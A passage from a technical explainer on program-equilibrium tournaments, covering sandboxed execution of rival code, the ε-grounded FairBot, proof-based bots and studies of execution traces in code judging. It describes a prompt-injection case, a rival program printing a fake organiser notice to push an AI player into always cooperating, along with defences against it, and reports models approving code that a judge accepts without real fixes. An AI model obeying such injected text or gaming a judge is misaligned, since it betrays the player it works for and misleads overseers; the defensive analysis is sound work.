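    if output in (b"C", b"D"):
        return output.decode()
    return "INVALID"
```

This code compares the output with the two legal moves. It never searches a longer text for a "C" or a "D", because a message such as "Cannot decide" could then count as cooperation. The player's machine then writes the result to the match record, so the rival never needs access to it.

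### What the model should see

A sandbox limits what a program can do, but it doesn't make the program's output safe for a language model to read. Models can mistake text in a file or program output for instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. A rival's program could print a fake notice from the tournament organiser, saying that the checks are complete and that the model should submit a program that always cooperates. The same message could appear in an error report, a variable name or a string in the trace.

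The function above keeps such text away from the model, which receives only one of five fixed words however much the rival prints. This is enough for most questions, because the player wants to know which move the rival makes.

If the model needs the reason for a rival's move, it can read a cleaned trace, which might contain line numbers, the branches taken and numerical values, with each string replaced by its length. For the checksum rival described earlier, the trace could show that the remainder was 41 and that the program didn't take the branch to "D". The model doesn't need the program's printed output. Limiting the trace to a few hundred entries stops a long loop from filling the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once.

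Cleaning the output doesn't protect a model that also reads the rival's source code, because comments and strings in the code can contain the same messages. Removing the comments helps, but the program may need its strings to run correctly. It is safer to separate the jobs. One model, which has no access to the network or passwords and can't submit a program, reads the source and returns a short list of inputs to test. Ordinary code checks that each input has the right format and runs it in the sandbox. A second model, or a fixed rule, then chooses the player's program from the parsed results.

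Wang and Zheng recommend this kind of separation and built Sandlock to enforce it. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network access, and that text is never passed to the stage that does. They note that a deceived first stage can still pass bad information to the next one. In a program game, it might leave out the one input that would expose the rival, but it couldn't send the player's passwords anywhere.

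Telling the model to ignore instructions in the code is much weaker protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's abilities. If the model can read secrets and use the network, it can still leak them when the warning fails.

### What a tournament organiser should publish

A player's test is useful only if it matches the conditions of the real game. If the tournament uses another version of Python or a stricter time limit, the same rival may return a different move. The organiser should publish the complete environment as a downloadable image, with a digital fingerprint so players can check they have the right one. Jarmak recommends tying every test result to the exact versions of the program, the checker and the environment that produced it. The players and the organiser can then repeat the match and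 compare results.

The rules should also cover details that are easy to overlook:

- the exact text each program receives, including comments, spaces and line endings
- the form of the history and whose moves it contains
- the clock setting and the method for choosing random seeds
- the limits on time, memory, processes and output, and the hardware used to measure time
- whether one program may run the other, and whose time limit that uses
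- the result of a timeout, a crash or an illegal move

If the organiser removes comments or changes the line endings before the match, a rival that checks the length of the other player's source code may defect in the real game after cooperating in every test.

Random seeds have to be repeatable but not predictable, because players who know the seed before they submit can write programs that exploit it. The organiser can publish a fingerprint of the seed in advance and reveal the seed after the match, so anyone can check that it didn't change. Each program should also have its own random sequence. If two programs share one, an extra random choice by the first changes the numbers the second receives.

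A timeout needs a definite result because it affects how players write their programs. Under the usual payoffs, if a timeout counts as a defection, a program that stalls against a cooperator earns 5 points, the same as if it had returned "D" immediately. Stalling then gives it no new way to score. If a timeout counts as cooperation, two programs that get stuck running each other both earn 3 points without ever choosing a move. If the organiser replays the match with a new seed, a program can stall whenever its random numbers look unfavourable. Counting timeouts as defections is the simplest rule, though it also punishes honest programs that are merely slow. (Rivals that stall on purpose also raise problems for the player who is testing them.)

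One program may also time out because it is waiting for the other. The organiser can prevent this by supplying a function that runs the rival with a shorter time limit than the player's program has. If the rival takes too long, the function returns `TIMEOUT`, and the player's program still has time to choose a move.

A program that needs 0.9 seconds on the organiser's computer may need 1.1 on a player's laptop, so it would pass a one-second limit on one and fail it on the other. Wasmtime can avoid this with a feature called fuel, which gives a program a fixed allowance of work instead of time. Fiasco and colleagues describe fuel as slower but more precise than Wasmtime's other method of stopping a program. Without fuel or a similar counter, the organiser's computer has to give the official result, and a player should treat any rival that finishes near the limit as unpredictable.

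## Running the rival on your own source code

In a sandbox, the player can pass their own source code to the rival's program and see which move it returns. In a one-shot game, the rival's program receives the same source code in actual play, so a single run can establish the move that reading could only estimate. This is harder when the rival's program isn't final, makes random choices, or runs the player's program in turn.

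### When one run is enough

A deterministic program that halts always returns the same output for the same input. If it returns "C" when tested on the input it will receive in the game, it will also return "C" in the game, however tangled its code is. A computer can run a checksum in a fraction of a millisecond, even one that a careful reader couldn't work out by hand.

Tests usually leave a gap. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player who sees a program's behaviour only on test inputs can't detect what it does on others. A one-shot game closes that gap, because the rival will receive only one input and the player can test that one. The result carries over to the game under four conditions:

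- The player tests the code that the rival actually submitted.
- The input matches the player's own submission character for character.
- Nothing else affects the output, such as random numbers, the clock or saved files.
- The program halts within the game's limits on time and memory.

The second condition is easy to break by accident, for example by adding a comment after the test.

For the same reason, a player who sees "C" can't switch to a defecting program and count on the same answer. Each prediction applies to one candidate program. The player should write several candidates, work out the result of the match for each, and submit the one that earns the most. Each match takes two runs, one of the rival on the candidate's source code and one of the candidate on the rival's. Take this rival:

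```python
def rival(opp_source):
    if 'return "D"' in opp_source:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

| Last line of the candidate | Candidate's move | Rival's move | Player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return "C"` | C | C | 3 |
| `return "D"` | D | D | 1 |
| `return chr(68)` | D | C | 5 |

In Python, `chr(68)` produces the letter D, so the third candidate defects without containing the text that the rival searches for. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs had this weakness because they searched each other's code for particular words. He thought that the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

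The procedure finds only the best of the candidates that the player tries. Against the exact-copy program, for example, a player who doesn't think of submitting a copy earns at most 1 point.

If the rival makes random choices, one run shows only one of its possible moves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which a second run changes the outcome. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4 and keep $2. Player 1's program first runs player 2's program and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns the $4.

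If player 1's program tests player 2's program with a single run, player 2 can profit from a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. It passes the test with probability 0.75 and then keeps $3 on average (a quarter of $6 plus three quarters of $2), for an expected $2.25, compared with $2 for an honest program. If player 1's program requires fair results from two independent runs, the greedy program passes with probability 0.5625 and its expected payoff falls to about $1.69. With two runs, no rate of greed gives player 2 a higher expected payoff than an honest program.

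### Testing before submission and running during play

A language model can run the rival's program while choosing which program to submit, or it can submit a program that runs the rival's program during the game.

Testing before submission lets the model compare many candidate programs and revise its choice, but it needs the rival's final code, which neither player has when both submit at the same time. In the repeated games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied, a model had only the program its opponent used in the previous meta-round. If that program cooperated with everyone, the best reply to it is to defect. But if the opponent has since switched to a program that punishes defectors, the model gets 1 point instead of the expected 5.

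A program that runs the rival during play always has the rival's current version, because the game supplies it as input. However, the player has to fix the decision rule in advance, where the rival can read it, and the nested run has to finish within the program's time limit.

The models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments mostly adapted between meta-rounds. Their programs used the opponent's source code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. A language model judge classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied more on the history of play. That makes sense in a ten-round match, where the opponent's moves soon reveal a change of program, but a one-shot game has no earlier moves to reveal it.

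The simplest program that uses simulation during play copies whatever the rival does. Here `run` executes a program on the given source code and returns its move:

```python
def mirror(opp_source):
    return run(opp_source, MY_SOURCE)
```

This works well if the players submit in turn. Once the first player has committed to `mirror`, the second can test candidates against it and find that cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. Oesterheld made this point to Filan and added that the approach fails when both players submit such a program at once.

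### The infinite regress

If two `mirror` programs play each other, the first runs the second to find out its move, the second runs the first for the same reason, and so on, without any copy reaching a decision. The match ends when the programs run out of time or memory. If the rules count that as a defection, both players get 1 point.

A counter could stop the regress. Each nested run would lower it by one, and the program that reached zero would cooperate. Every program above it would copy that move. But the counter has to be part of the input, so a rival could read it, cooperate whenever it indicated a nested run, and defect in the real game.

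Repeated games with a known last round have a similar weakness, and ending the game at random removes it. Stopping nested simulations at random can remove the weakness there too.

### How the ε-grounded FairBot works

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that adds one random choice to `mirror`. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for a small probability, such as 0.05:

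```python
def fair_bot(opp_source):
    if random.random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return run(opp_source, MY_SOURCE)
```

A program called the ε-grounded FairBot first draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, FairBot cooperates without examining the rival. Otherwise, it runs the rival with FairBot's source code as input and copies the rival's move.

Suppose programs A and B both work this way, with ε at 0.05. A draws 0.62, so it runs B. The simulated B draws 0.31, so it runs A. This second A draws 0.02 and cooperates. The simulated B copies that move, and the original A copies the simulated B. The chain can be longer or shorter, but it ends with probability 1 and can only end in cooperation, so both players get 3 points.

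Each program in the chain starts another simulation with probability 1 − ε, so the probability of *k* nested simulations is (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>ε. The average is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε is 0.05. About half of all chains have 13 or fewer simulations, but about one in a hundred has 90 or more. The real B also runs its own chain, so the whole match averages 38 simulations.

The online post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which includes a short Python version of the program, lists long running times as a weakness. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could skip the calls by recognising that two such programs only pass a "C" up the chain.

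The random numbers have to differ between nested runs. A sandbox that starts every run from the same seed to make tests repeatable would give A and B the same first number each time. If that number were above ε, they would run each other forever. The sandbox can keep the match repeatable by deriving a new seed for each nested run from one master seed.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating with probability ε corresponds to cooperating in the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round. The program thus gives a one-shot game some of the incentives of a repeated one, even though no earlier rounds take place.

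The ε-grounded FairBot depends only on what the rival does, unlike the exact-copy program. An extra comment or a renamed variable in the rival's code makes no difference unless it changes the rival's move. The two programs can use different values of ε, and one can be the plain `mirror`, because one random stopping rule is enough to end the chain.

### How small ε has to be

For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, no other program can earn more than 3 points against the ε-grounded FairBot. A program that always defects meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise. It earns

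5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2. But a rival that defects only some of the time can do better than one that always defects, so the limit has to be lower.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates when it receives the FairBot's source code. The FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and copies a simulated rival the rest of the time, so it cooperates with probability

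*q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

The rival's real move and its simulated move come from separate random draws, so the two programs' moves are independent. Adding up the rival's points from mutual cooperation, successful defection and mutual defection gives

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*.

Substituting for *q* turns this into

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*<sup>2</sup>.

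When *p* is 1, the result is 3, as it should be. The curve bends downwards, so full cooperation is the rival's best choice only if the curve is still rising or level at *p* = 1. Its slope there is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, which is zero or positive exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

| ε | Average nested simulations | Rival always defects | Rival cooperates half the time | Rival cooperates 90% of the time | Rival always cooperates |
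|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.20 | 2.34 | 2.91 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.01 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3 |

The last four columns show the rival's expected points. The simulation counts are for a match between two FairBots. At 0.4, constant defection still looks unprofitable, but a rival that cooperates 90% of the time can expect slightly more than 3 points.

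The derivation covers any rival that halts and can't tell a simulation from the real game, including rivals that run other programs themselves. Each of them has some probability *p* of cooperating on this input, and nothing else about it affects the payoff. (Rivals that stall or detect a test need separate treatment.)

The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 when the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5. Defecting then gains 1 point whatever the other player does. With a temptation payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, which favours rivals that defect just often enough to keep the FairBot mostly cooperative.

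A player who can spare the running time should choose an ε well below the limit. Against a constant defector, the FairBot earns 0.95 points on average at ε = 0.05 but only 0.67 at ε = 1/3. It would earn 1 point by defecting every time.

### Rivals that cooperate with everyone

The FairBot always cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 3 points when defecting would have earned 5. This can matter in a tournament, since Oesterheld guessed in the interview with Filan that perhaps 30% of entries don't work as intended.

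The player's program could first run the rival on the source code of a program that always defects, and defect if the rival cooperates. This check would sometimes misjudge another FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with a defector with probability ε. It would also backfire against a rival whose reply depends on how the player's program treats unconditional cooperators.

Oesterheld described how an opponent could build such a trap by choosing at random from a list of programs. The first cooperates with everyone. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who exploits the first program loses the cooperation of the second. Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator therefore depends on whether its author more likely made a mistake or set a trap.

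### Why three players break the method

With three players, each program has two rivals to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the expected number of simulations grows to about 613 at the tenth level.

Some branches stop, but the others multiply faster. Let *f* be the probability that the whole process ends. It ends if the program stops at once, or if it starts two simulations and both end, so

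*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*<sup>2</sup>.

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the programs finish can't exceed the smaller solution. At ε = 0.05, the programs have about a 5% chance of finishing. If ε is 1/2 or more, they finish with probability 1, but each program ignores its rivals at least half the time.

In some games, a program can simulate just one rival chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where this works, because defecting punishes everyone and nobody needs to know who defected first. (Its limit on ε also happens to be 1/3, though the game and the calculation are different.)

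This approach fails when a program has to punish the right player. In another of their games, player 1 can take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or the reverse. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 and observes a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection. Player 1 can't tell which from one simulation, and could end up rewarding the player who defected first.

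### Stopping every branch at the same point

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.84, 0.02. Each program looks for the first number below ε and finds three numbers before it. It then simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists:

1. With three numbers removed, the list begins with 0.02, so the simulated programs act at once, as if in round one.
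2. With two numbers removed, the list begins with 0.84. The simulated programs work out what happened in round one and respond to it.
3. With one number removed, they respond to rounds one and two.
4. The real programs, with the full list, respond to all three simulated rounds.

All the branches stop at the same number, so the process ends. Each program gets a full history of the simulated rounds, which shows which program defected first. A simulated program can't determine how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

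The method still repeats a lot of work. With three programs and ten earlier rounds, a direct implementation makes more than a million simulated calls. Only 30 of these are distinct, one for each program in each round, so saving and reusing the results avoids nearly all the calls. Without saved results, the expected running time is infinite when at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2, even though the programs finish with probability 1.

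The programs also have to base their moves on the shared numbers. If a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the others receive a special mark instead of its move and can punish it for this.

Under these rules, Cooper and colleagues prove a result much like Tennenholtz's. The programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, including by coordinated randomising, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves against opponents trying to minimise their payoff.

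The players have to agree on more than they do with the two-player FairBot. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε would still halt but would no longer exactly match a repeated game. A tournament organiser can avoid this by publishing the list format and a common ε. Players in a less formal setting would first have to agree on one of many possible sources of public random numbers.

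### What simulation can't do without shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

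Now suppose each program has its own private list of random numbers. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a number that comes after the stopping point in its list. When another pirate's program simulates pirate 1, it supplies its own list. That number stays the same in every simulated round, so pirate 1 defects in all of them or in none.

Each of the other two pirates therefore detects the defection independently with probability 3/4, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 earns 10.75 gold pieces on average, more than the 10 it would earn by cooperating. If the others respond to a detected defection by defecting themselves, pirate 1 still earns about 10.66. With a shared list, both would see the same defection and hire lawyers together, leaving pirate 1 with 9.

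Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, full cooperation among the pirates can't be an equilibrium for any programs that examine their rivals only by running them. (The proof excludes programs that run forever in response to certain moves by a rival.) Exactly which outcomes programs that rely on simulation can sustain is still unknown.

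Private randomness is enough in some games, including those where each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's score, regardless of the other moves. The game in which player 1 moves points between players 2 and 3 is one of these, and the programs can sustain full cooperation in it if ε is below 1/6. The two-player FairBot doesn't need shared randomness either.

### Looking for a proof instead

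A program can also try to prove what its rival will do. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), one of Critch and colleagues' programs, cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its rival will cooperate with it.

Two DupocBots cooperate when *k* is large enough, even though they seem to face the same regress as two `mirror` programs, since each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains why. It states that, for any statement, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself.

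Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If it has a short enough proof, DupocBot's search will find the proof, and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this link just from DupocBot's code. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove the statement, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. (The original theorem ignores proof length, but Critch's bounded version covers searches with a limit.)

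The same reasoning can produce a bad result. CupodBot reverses the moves and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the rival will defect. Two CupodBots with large search limits both defect because each proves that the other will, even though their rule sounds more generous.

| Rival | ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 | DupocBot with a large search limit |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates |
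| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Cooperates 5% of the time | Defects |
| Cooperates, but with no short proof | Cooperates | Defects |

DupocBot is safer against defectors and doesn't need random numbers. The FairBot is much easier to build, and because it only has to run the other program, it works on programs too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example.

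Players don't have to use the same approach to cooperate. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other. The FairBot either cooperates or copies DupocBot, so if DupocBot cooperates, the FairBot does too. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that the FairBot will. So if the FairBot's cooperation is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then shows that it is provable. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the FairBot does too.

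An easier case is CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the rival's. The FairBot's code guarantees this implication directly, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

To avoid helping unconditional cooperators, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the rival defects against a constant defector. The FairBot sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, so PrudentBot has to accept a high probability of defection instead of certainty. With ε at 0.05, PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot if the probability it requires is 95% or less. If it requires 99%, it defects, and the FairBot then defects 95% of the time as well.

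For simplicity, Oesterheld's note treats DupocBot's search as unlimited. A FairBot that runs a real DupocBot has to wait for the search to finish, so the two could still fail to cooperate under a tight time limit.

### Machine-checked results for proof-based programs

Arguments in which programs prove things about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues produced a version of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of its about 159,000 lines over two months. Because of this checking, nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning, but people still have to make sure that the definitions describe the intended game.

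The project confirms that DupocBot cooperates with itself for large *k*. It also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same search limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof about the match into another proof of the same length. The two bots' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together. If they succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so both searches must fail. DupocBot therefore defects and gets 5 points, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, whatever the limit.

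Duclaux and colleagues analysed 12 programs, including several that simulate their rivals, but all of them are deterministic. The ε-grounded FairBot isn't among them, so the claim that it cooperates with DupocBot still rests on Oesterheld's written proof.

Some matches between the 12 programs also remain open. CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof that its rival is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This search has to fail against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to *k* symbols fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. Running the programs could settle the question because both searches are finite, but they would take far too long for large *k*.

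## What execution results add to a model's judgement

When a player runs the final version of a deterministic rival on the live input, the result shows what the rival will do, so the model doesn't need to predict it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a computational proof of the program's behaviour.

It is harder to judge behaviour that no run has shown. In a repeated game, the player may have tried 20 of the 1,023 possible histories, or a run may have stopped at the time limit. A model then has to combine the code with the results it has. Take this rival, where `history` lists the player's moves:

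```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    grudge = 0
    for move in history:
        if move == "D":
            grudge = grudge + 3
        else:
            grudge = max(0, grudge - 1)
    if grudge > 5:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

After the history D, C, D, the rival's program returns "C". A trace also shows that `grudge` has reached 5, the highest value at which the rival still cooperates. A player who saw only the output might conclude that the rival is forgiving. With the code and the value of `grudge`, a model can work out moves that nobody has observed. If the player cooperates next, `grudge` falls to 4 and the rival cooperates again. If the player defects, it rises to 8, and the rival then defects for three rounds even if the player cooperates in all of them.

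Traces don't always help this much. Rahmani cites earlier studies with mixed results. In one, adding traces to human-written functions made models less accurate, possibly because the models were matching the format of the trace instead of following the execution. Other studies found traces more useful as a tool for a model working on a problem than as general training material.

The trace also has to come from a real run. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (2025) describes a way to detect malicious code that uses a language model's step-by-step simulation of the program as the trace. The model's answers vary, so two equivalent programs can get different traces. Predicting a trace is a form of reading and adds no new evidence about the program.

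### FALCON: judging one run instead of all the code

The clearest measurement of what a trace adds comes from computer security. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, present FALCON, a system that looks for security flaws in code written by AI models. One model attacks the code, and a separate verifier judges what happened:

1. For each function under test, the attacking model writes short scripts called probes, usually five to ten. Each probe calls the function with a hostile input. The attacker must not state the correct output or say whether the code is secure.
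2. A faithfulness check rejects probes that don't really test the function. Some replace it with their own version, and others perform the dangerous operation themselves and then report it as a flaw.
3. A sandbox runs the remaining probes and records the input, the return value, any errors, side effects and the chain of function calls.
4. The verifier first looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules. One rule checks whether the function leaked a marked file from outside the folder it may use. A language model judges only the traces that the rules leave unresolved, and it never sees the source code.
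5. The code counts as insecure if any trace shows a violation. It counts as secure if at least one valid probe ran and none found a violation. If no valid probe remains, the result is "no evidence".

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical programming tasks whose tests have known verdicts. They also asked models to judge every case on their own, from either the trace or the source code.

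| Model | Accuracy from source code | Accuracy from traces | Cost of judging source compared with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.16% | 87.99% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.00% | 78.31% | 2.0 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.23% | 83.19% | 4.2 times |

The models wrote much less when judging traces than when judging source code, even though the traces were longer. GPT-5.2 produced 160 tokens per verdict from a trace and 615 from source code. Le and colleagues explain that a model judging a trace has to decide whether one execution broke a rule, whereas with source code it has to think about many possible executions.

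GPT-5.2 missed 0.18% of the violations when given traces, compared with 28.05% when given source code. It still wrongly flagged 23.92% of the secure cases with traces, down from 50.43% with source code. The crash check and the fixed rules did better than any of the models, with 97.54% accuracy and no model costs. In a program game, a few lines of ordinary code can just as easily check whether the rival defected against a player who had never defected. The model is more useful for choosing the runs and explaining surprising results.

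Part of the 27-point gap for GPT-5.2 comes from the difference between the two questions. A model given both the source code and the hostile input could also analyse just one execution. Testing a model this way would separate the benefit of having that input from the benefit of having the execution results.

### Who chooses the runs

The inputs in that accuracy test came from the benchmark and were designed to expose security flaws. A player facing a rival's program has to find such inputs first.

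Le and colleagues tested this step separately on code written by GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 was also the attacker and wrote one probe per task, the verifier reported a violation in 20.17% of the tasks. When it was asked for 10 to 20 probes, the figure rose to 40.34%. A single probe therefore missed many violations that a larger set exposed, although these figures are not detection rates, because some of the programs had no flaws. A weaker attacker, gpt-oss-20b, reached only 16.81% with the largest budget.

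A correct hint about which kind of flaw to look for didn't help GPT-5.4. With two to five probes, it found violations in 26.05% of tasks with the correct hint and 26.89% without a hint. A wrong hint lowered the rate to 16.81%. A player who runs only the tests that a first reading suggests could likewise miss a flaw, especially if the rival's code contains a conspicuous but harmless branch.

Traces also gave more reliable feedback when a model repeatedly revised its code. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to the CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The researchers compared the improvement measured by each kind of feedback with the improvement on hidden tests of whether the code worked and was secure.

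| Source of feedback | Reported improvement | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and traces (FALCON) | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Fixed rules applied to the source (CodeQL) | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model reading the source | 16.0 points | None |
| A model writing tests with expected outputs | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The model that read the source approved more and more programs, but they didn't improve. A rival could exploit this by rewriting a program until a model reader approves it, without changing when the program defects. Running the code isn't enough by itself either. The last method in the table also ran the code, but it relied on a model to predict the correct output.

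FALCON helped less on 186 tasks in full software projects, where it raised GPT-5.4's security pass rate from 20.25% to 25.27%, averaged over three coding tools. Most rival programs are closer in size to the short CWEval tasks.

### How far careful reading can go

Reading code can achieve more than FALCON's source-code judges did. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested how well Claude models could judge code in large projects without running it. The models could search the project's files and run small, separate Python scripts, but they couldn't run the project or its tests.

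The researchers gave the models a template to complete, called a certificate. In the main task, the model had to decide whether two patches, or sets of code changes, would pass and fail the same tests. It first wrote down what each patch changed, then traced each test through both versions and stated whether the results matched. If they didn't, it had to name a test that showed the difference. It could give its conclusion only after completing these steps.

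In one example from Django, a Python web framework, two patches were meant to shorten a year to its last two digits, and one of them called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Without the template, the model treated this as Python's built-in `format` function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the file had its own `format` function, which takes a date, so that patch would crash.

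| Task for Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard prompt | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 170 difficult pairs of patches | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Compare 200 AI-written patches with the correct fixes | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Answer 15 questions about code | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Find all parts of a bug in five guesses, 43 smaller cases | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Find all parts of a bug in five guesses, 90 cases | 43.3% | 47.8% |

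The template didn't help every model on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 84.5% to 91.5% at comparing patches with the correct fixes, but its score barely changed on the code questions and fell slightly on the 90 bugs. The certificates also took more work, with Opus needing about 28 steps instead of 10 on the difficult pairs.

The model still got 19 of those 170 pairs wrong. In about half of the errors, it called two patches equivalent when only one passed the tests. In the set of 200 patches, it sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed a library function's behaviour from its name. It also noticed real differences and wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant. A reader who does the same with an odd condition in a rival's program could miss the trigger.

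Ugare and Chandra wanted to avoid running code because a large project can take a lot of work to set up. Setup matters less for a rival's program of a few dozen lines, which may need only Python. A player can also combine reading the program with running it. In the certificate, the model predicts which branch the rival will take on each of several histories and which move it will return. The player then runs the program on those histories. If a prediction is wrong, the trace shows where the program first differs from the model's account.

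### Checking a suspicion before acting on it

In Gajjar's security system, a trained classifier flags code that looks vulnerable, and an agent then tries to exploit the suspected flaw in a sandbox. The system repairs the code only if the attack works. Gajjar trained and tested it on 120,000 files in Java, Python and C++, half of them vulnerable.

The agent tried three to five targeted attacks on files the classifier had flagged, with up to a minute of testing. These sandbox runs rejected 60.51% of the classifier's false alarms. Files the classifier had judged safe got one or two general attacks and 15 seconds of testing. These tests recovered 13.95% of the vulnerabilities the classifier had missed and produced false alarms at a rate of 3.20%.

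When Gajjar removed the sandbox step, unnecessary repairs rose by 131.7%. The share of vulnerabilities resolved from start to finish fell by 9.56 percentage points, from 69.74%. These success figures may be too high, because a repair counts as successful when the original classifier stops flagging the code, and the FALCON experiments showed that a model can satisfy an automated judge without fixing the problem.

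The sandbox tests also missed some real flaws because the sandbox didn't fully reproduce the conditions needed to trigger them. A player testing a suspected trigger faces the same problem. If the rival defects, the run confirms the suspicion and shows which input caused the defection. If the rival cooperates, the suspicion may have been wrong, or the player may have tried the wrong input. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm by turning mutual cooperation into mutual defection.

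### How much detail the model needs

A test can return only a verdict, such as "failed", or a full account of what happened. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes for models writing code. Each model had up to five attempts at a problem. In one version the attempts were independent, in another the model learned only that its previous attempt had failed, and in a third it saw details of up to two failed tests, including the input, expected output and actual output.

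| Model | Five independent attempts | "Failed" only | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

These figures show the share of 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark, that each model solved, averaged over three runs. The details helped every model, but they also revealed some of the correct answers. A player has no official list of correct moves for a rival's program, so the closest equivalent is to show the model the input, the move it predicted and the move the rival made.

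Some models made poor use of the feedback. Across two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

Models can also keep following a familiar rule when examples contradict it. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two rules. For instance, "remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the original order or sorting the result. Three examples showed which rule applied. The researchers then changed the example outputs to fit the other rule and checked whether the model's program changed to match.

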